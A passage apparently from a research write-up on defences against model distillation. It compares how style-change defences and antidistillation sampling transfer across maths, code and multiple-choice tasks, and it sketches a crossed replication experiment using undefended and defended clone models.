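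The most useful hint comes from Ngo and Chattopadhyay, who built their style changes from GSM8K and ARC, a multiple-choice science test. The defence worked about as well on MATH problems, which they had not used to build it, as on GSM8K. It had much less effect on multiple-choice questions, including those from ARC. So the type of task seems to have mattered more than whether the defender's data matched the attacker's prompts, at least for this defence.

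A small crossed experiment for antidistillation sampling would need two datasets for the loss, such as maths and code, and two prompt pools on the same subjects from other sources. In Jiang's results, removing the reasoning more than halved the clone's maths score but left its code score intact, so the subjects need separate tests. Using two proxies from different families would give four defended versions of the victim. With the undefended version and two prompt pools, each repeat would take ten clones. Five repeats would take 50, which is feasible because each clone is a short fine-tuning run of a small model.

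The replicator should first fine-tune one undefended clone on each prompt pool and compare it with the starting model. If the clone beats the starting model by only a point or two, no defence can produce a meaningful gap with that pool, and the computing time is better spent on a longer attack or a different pool.
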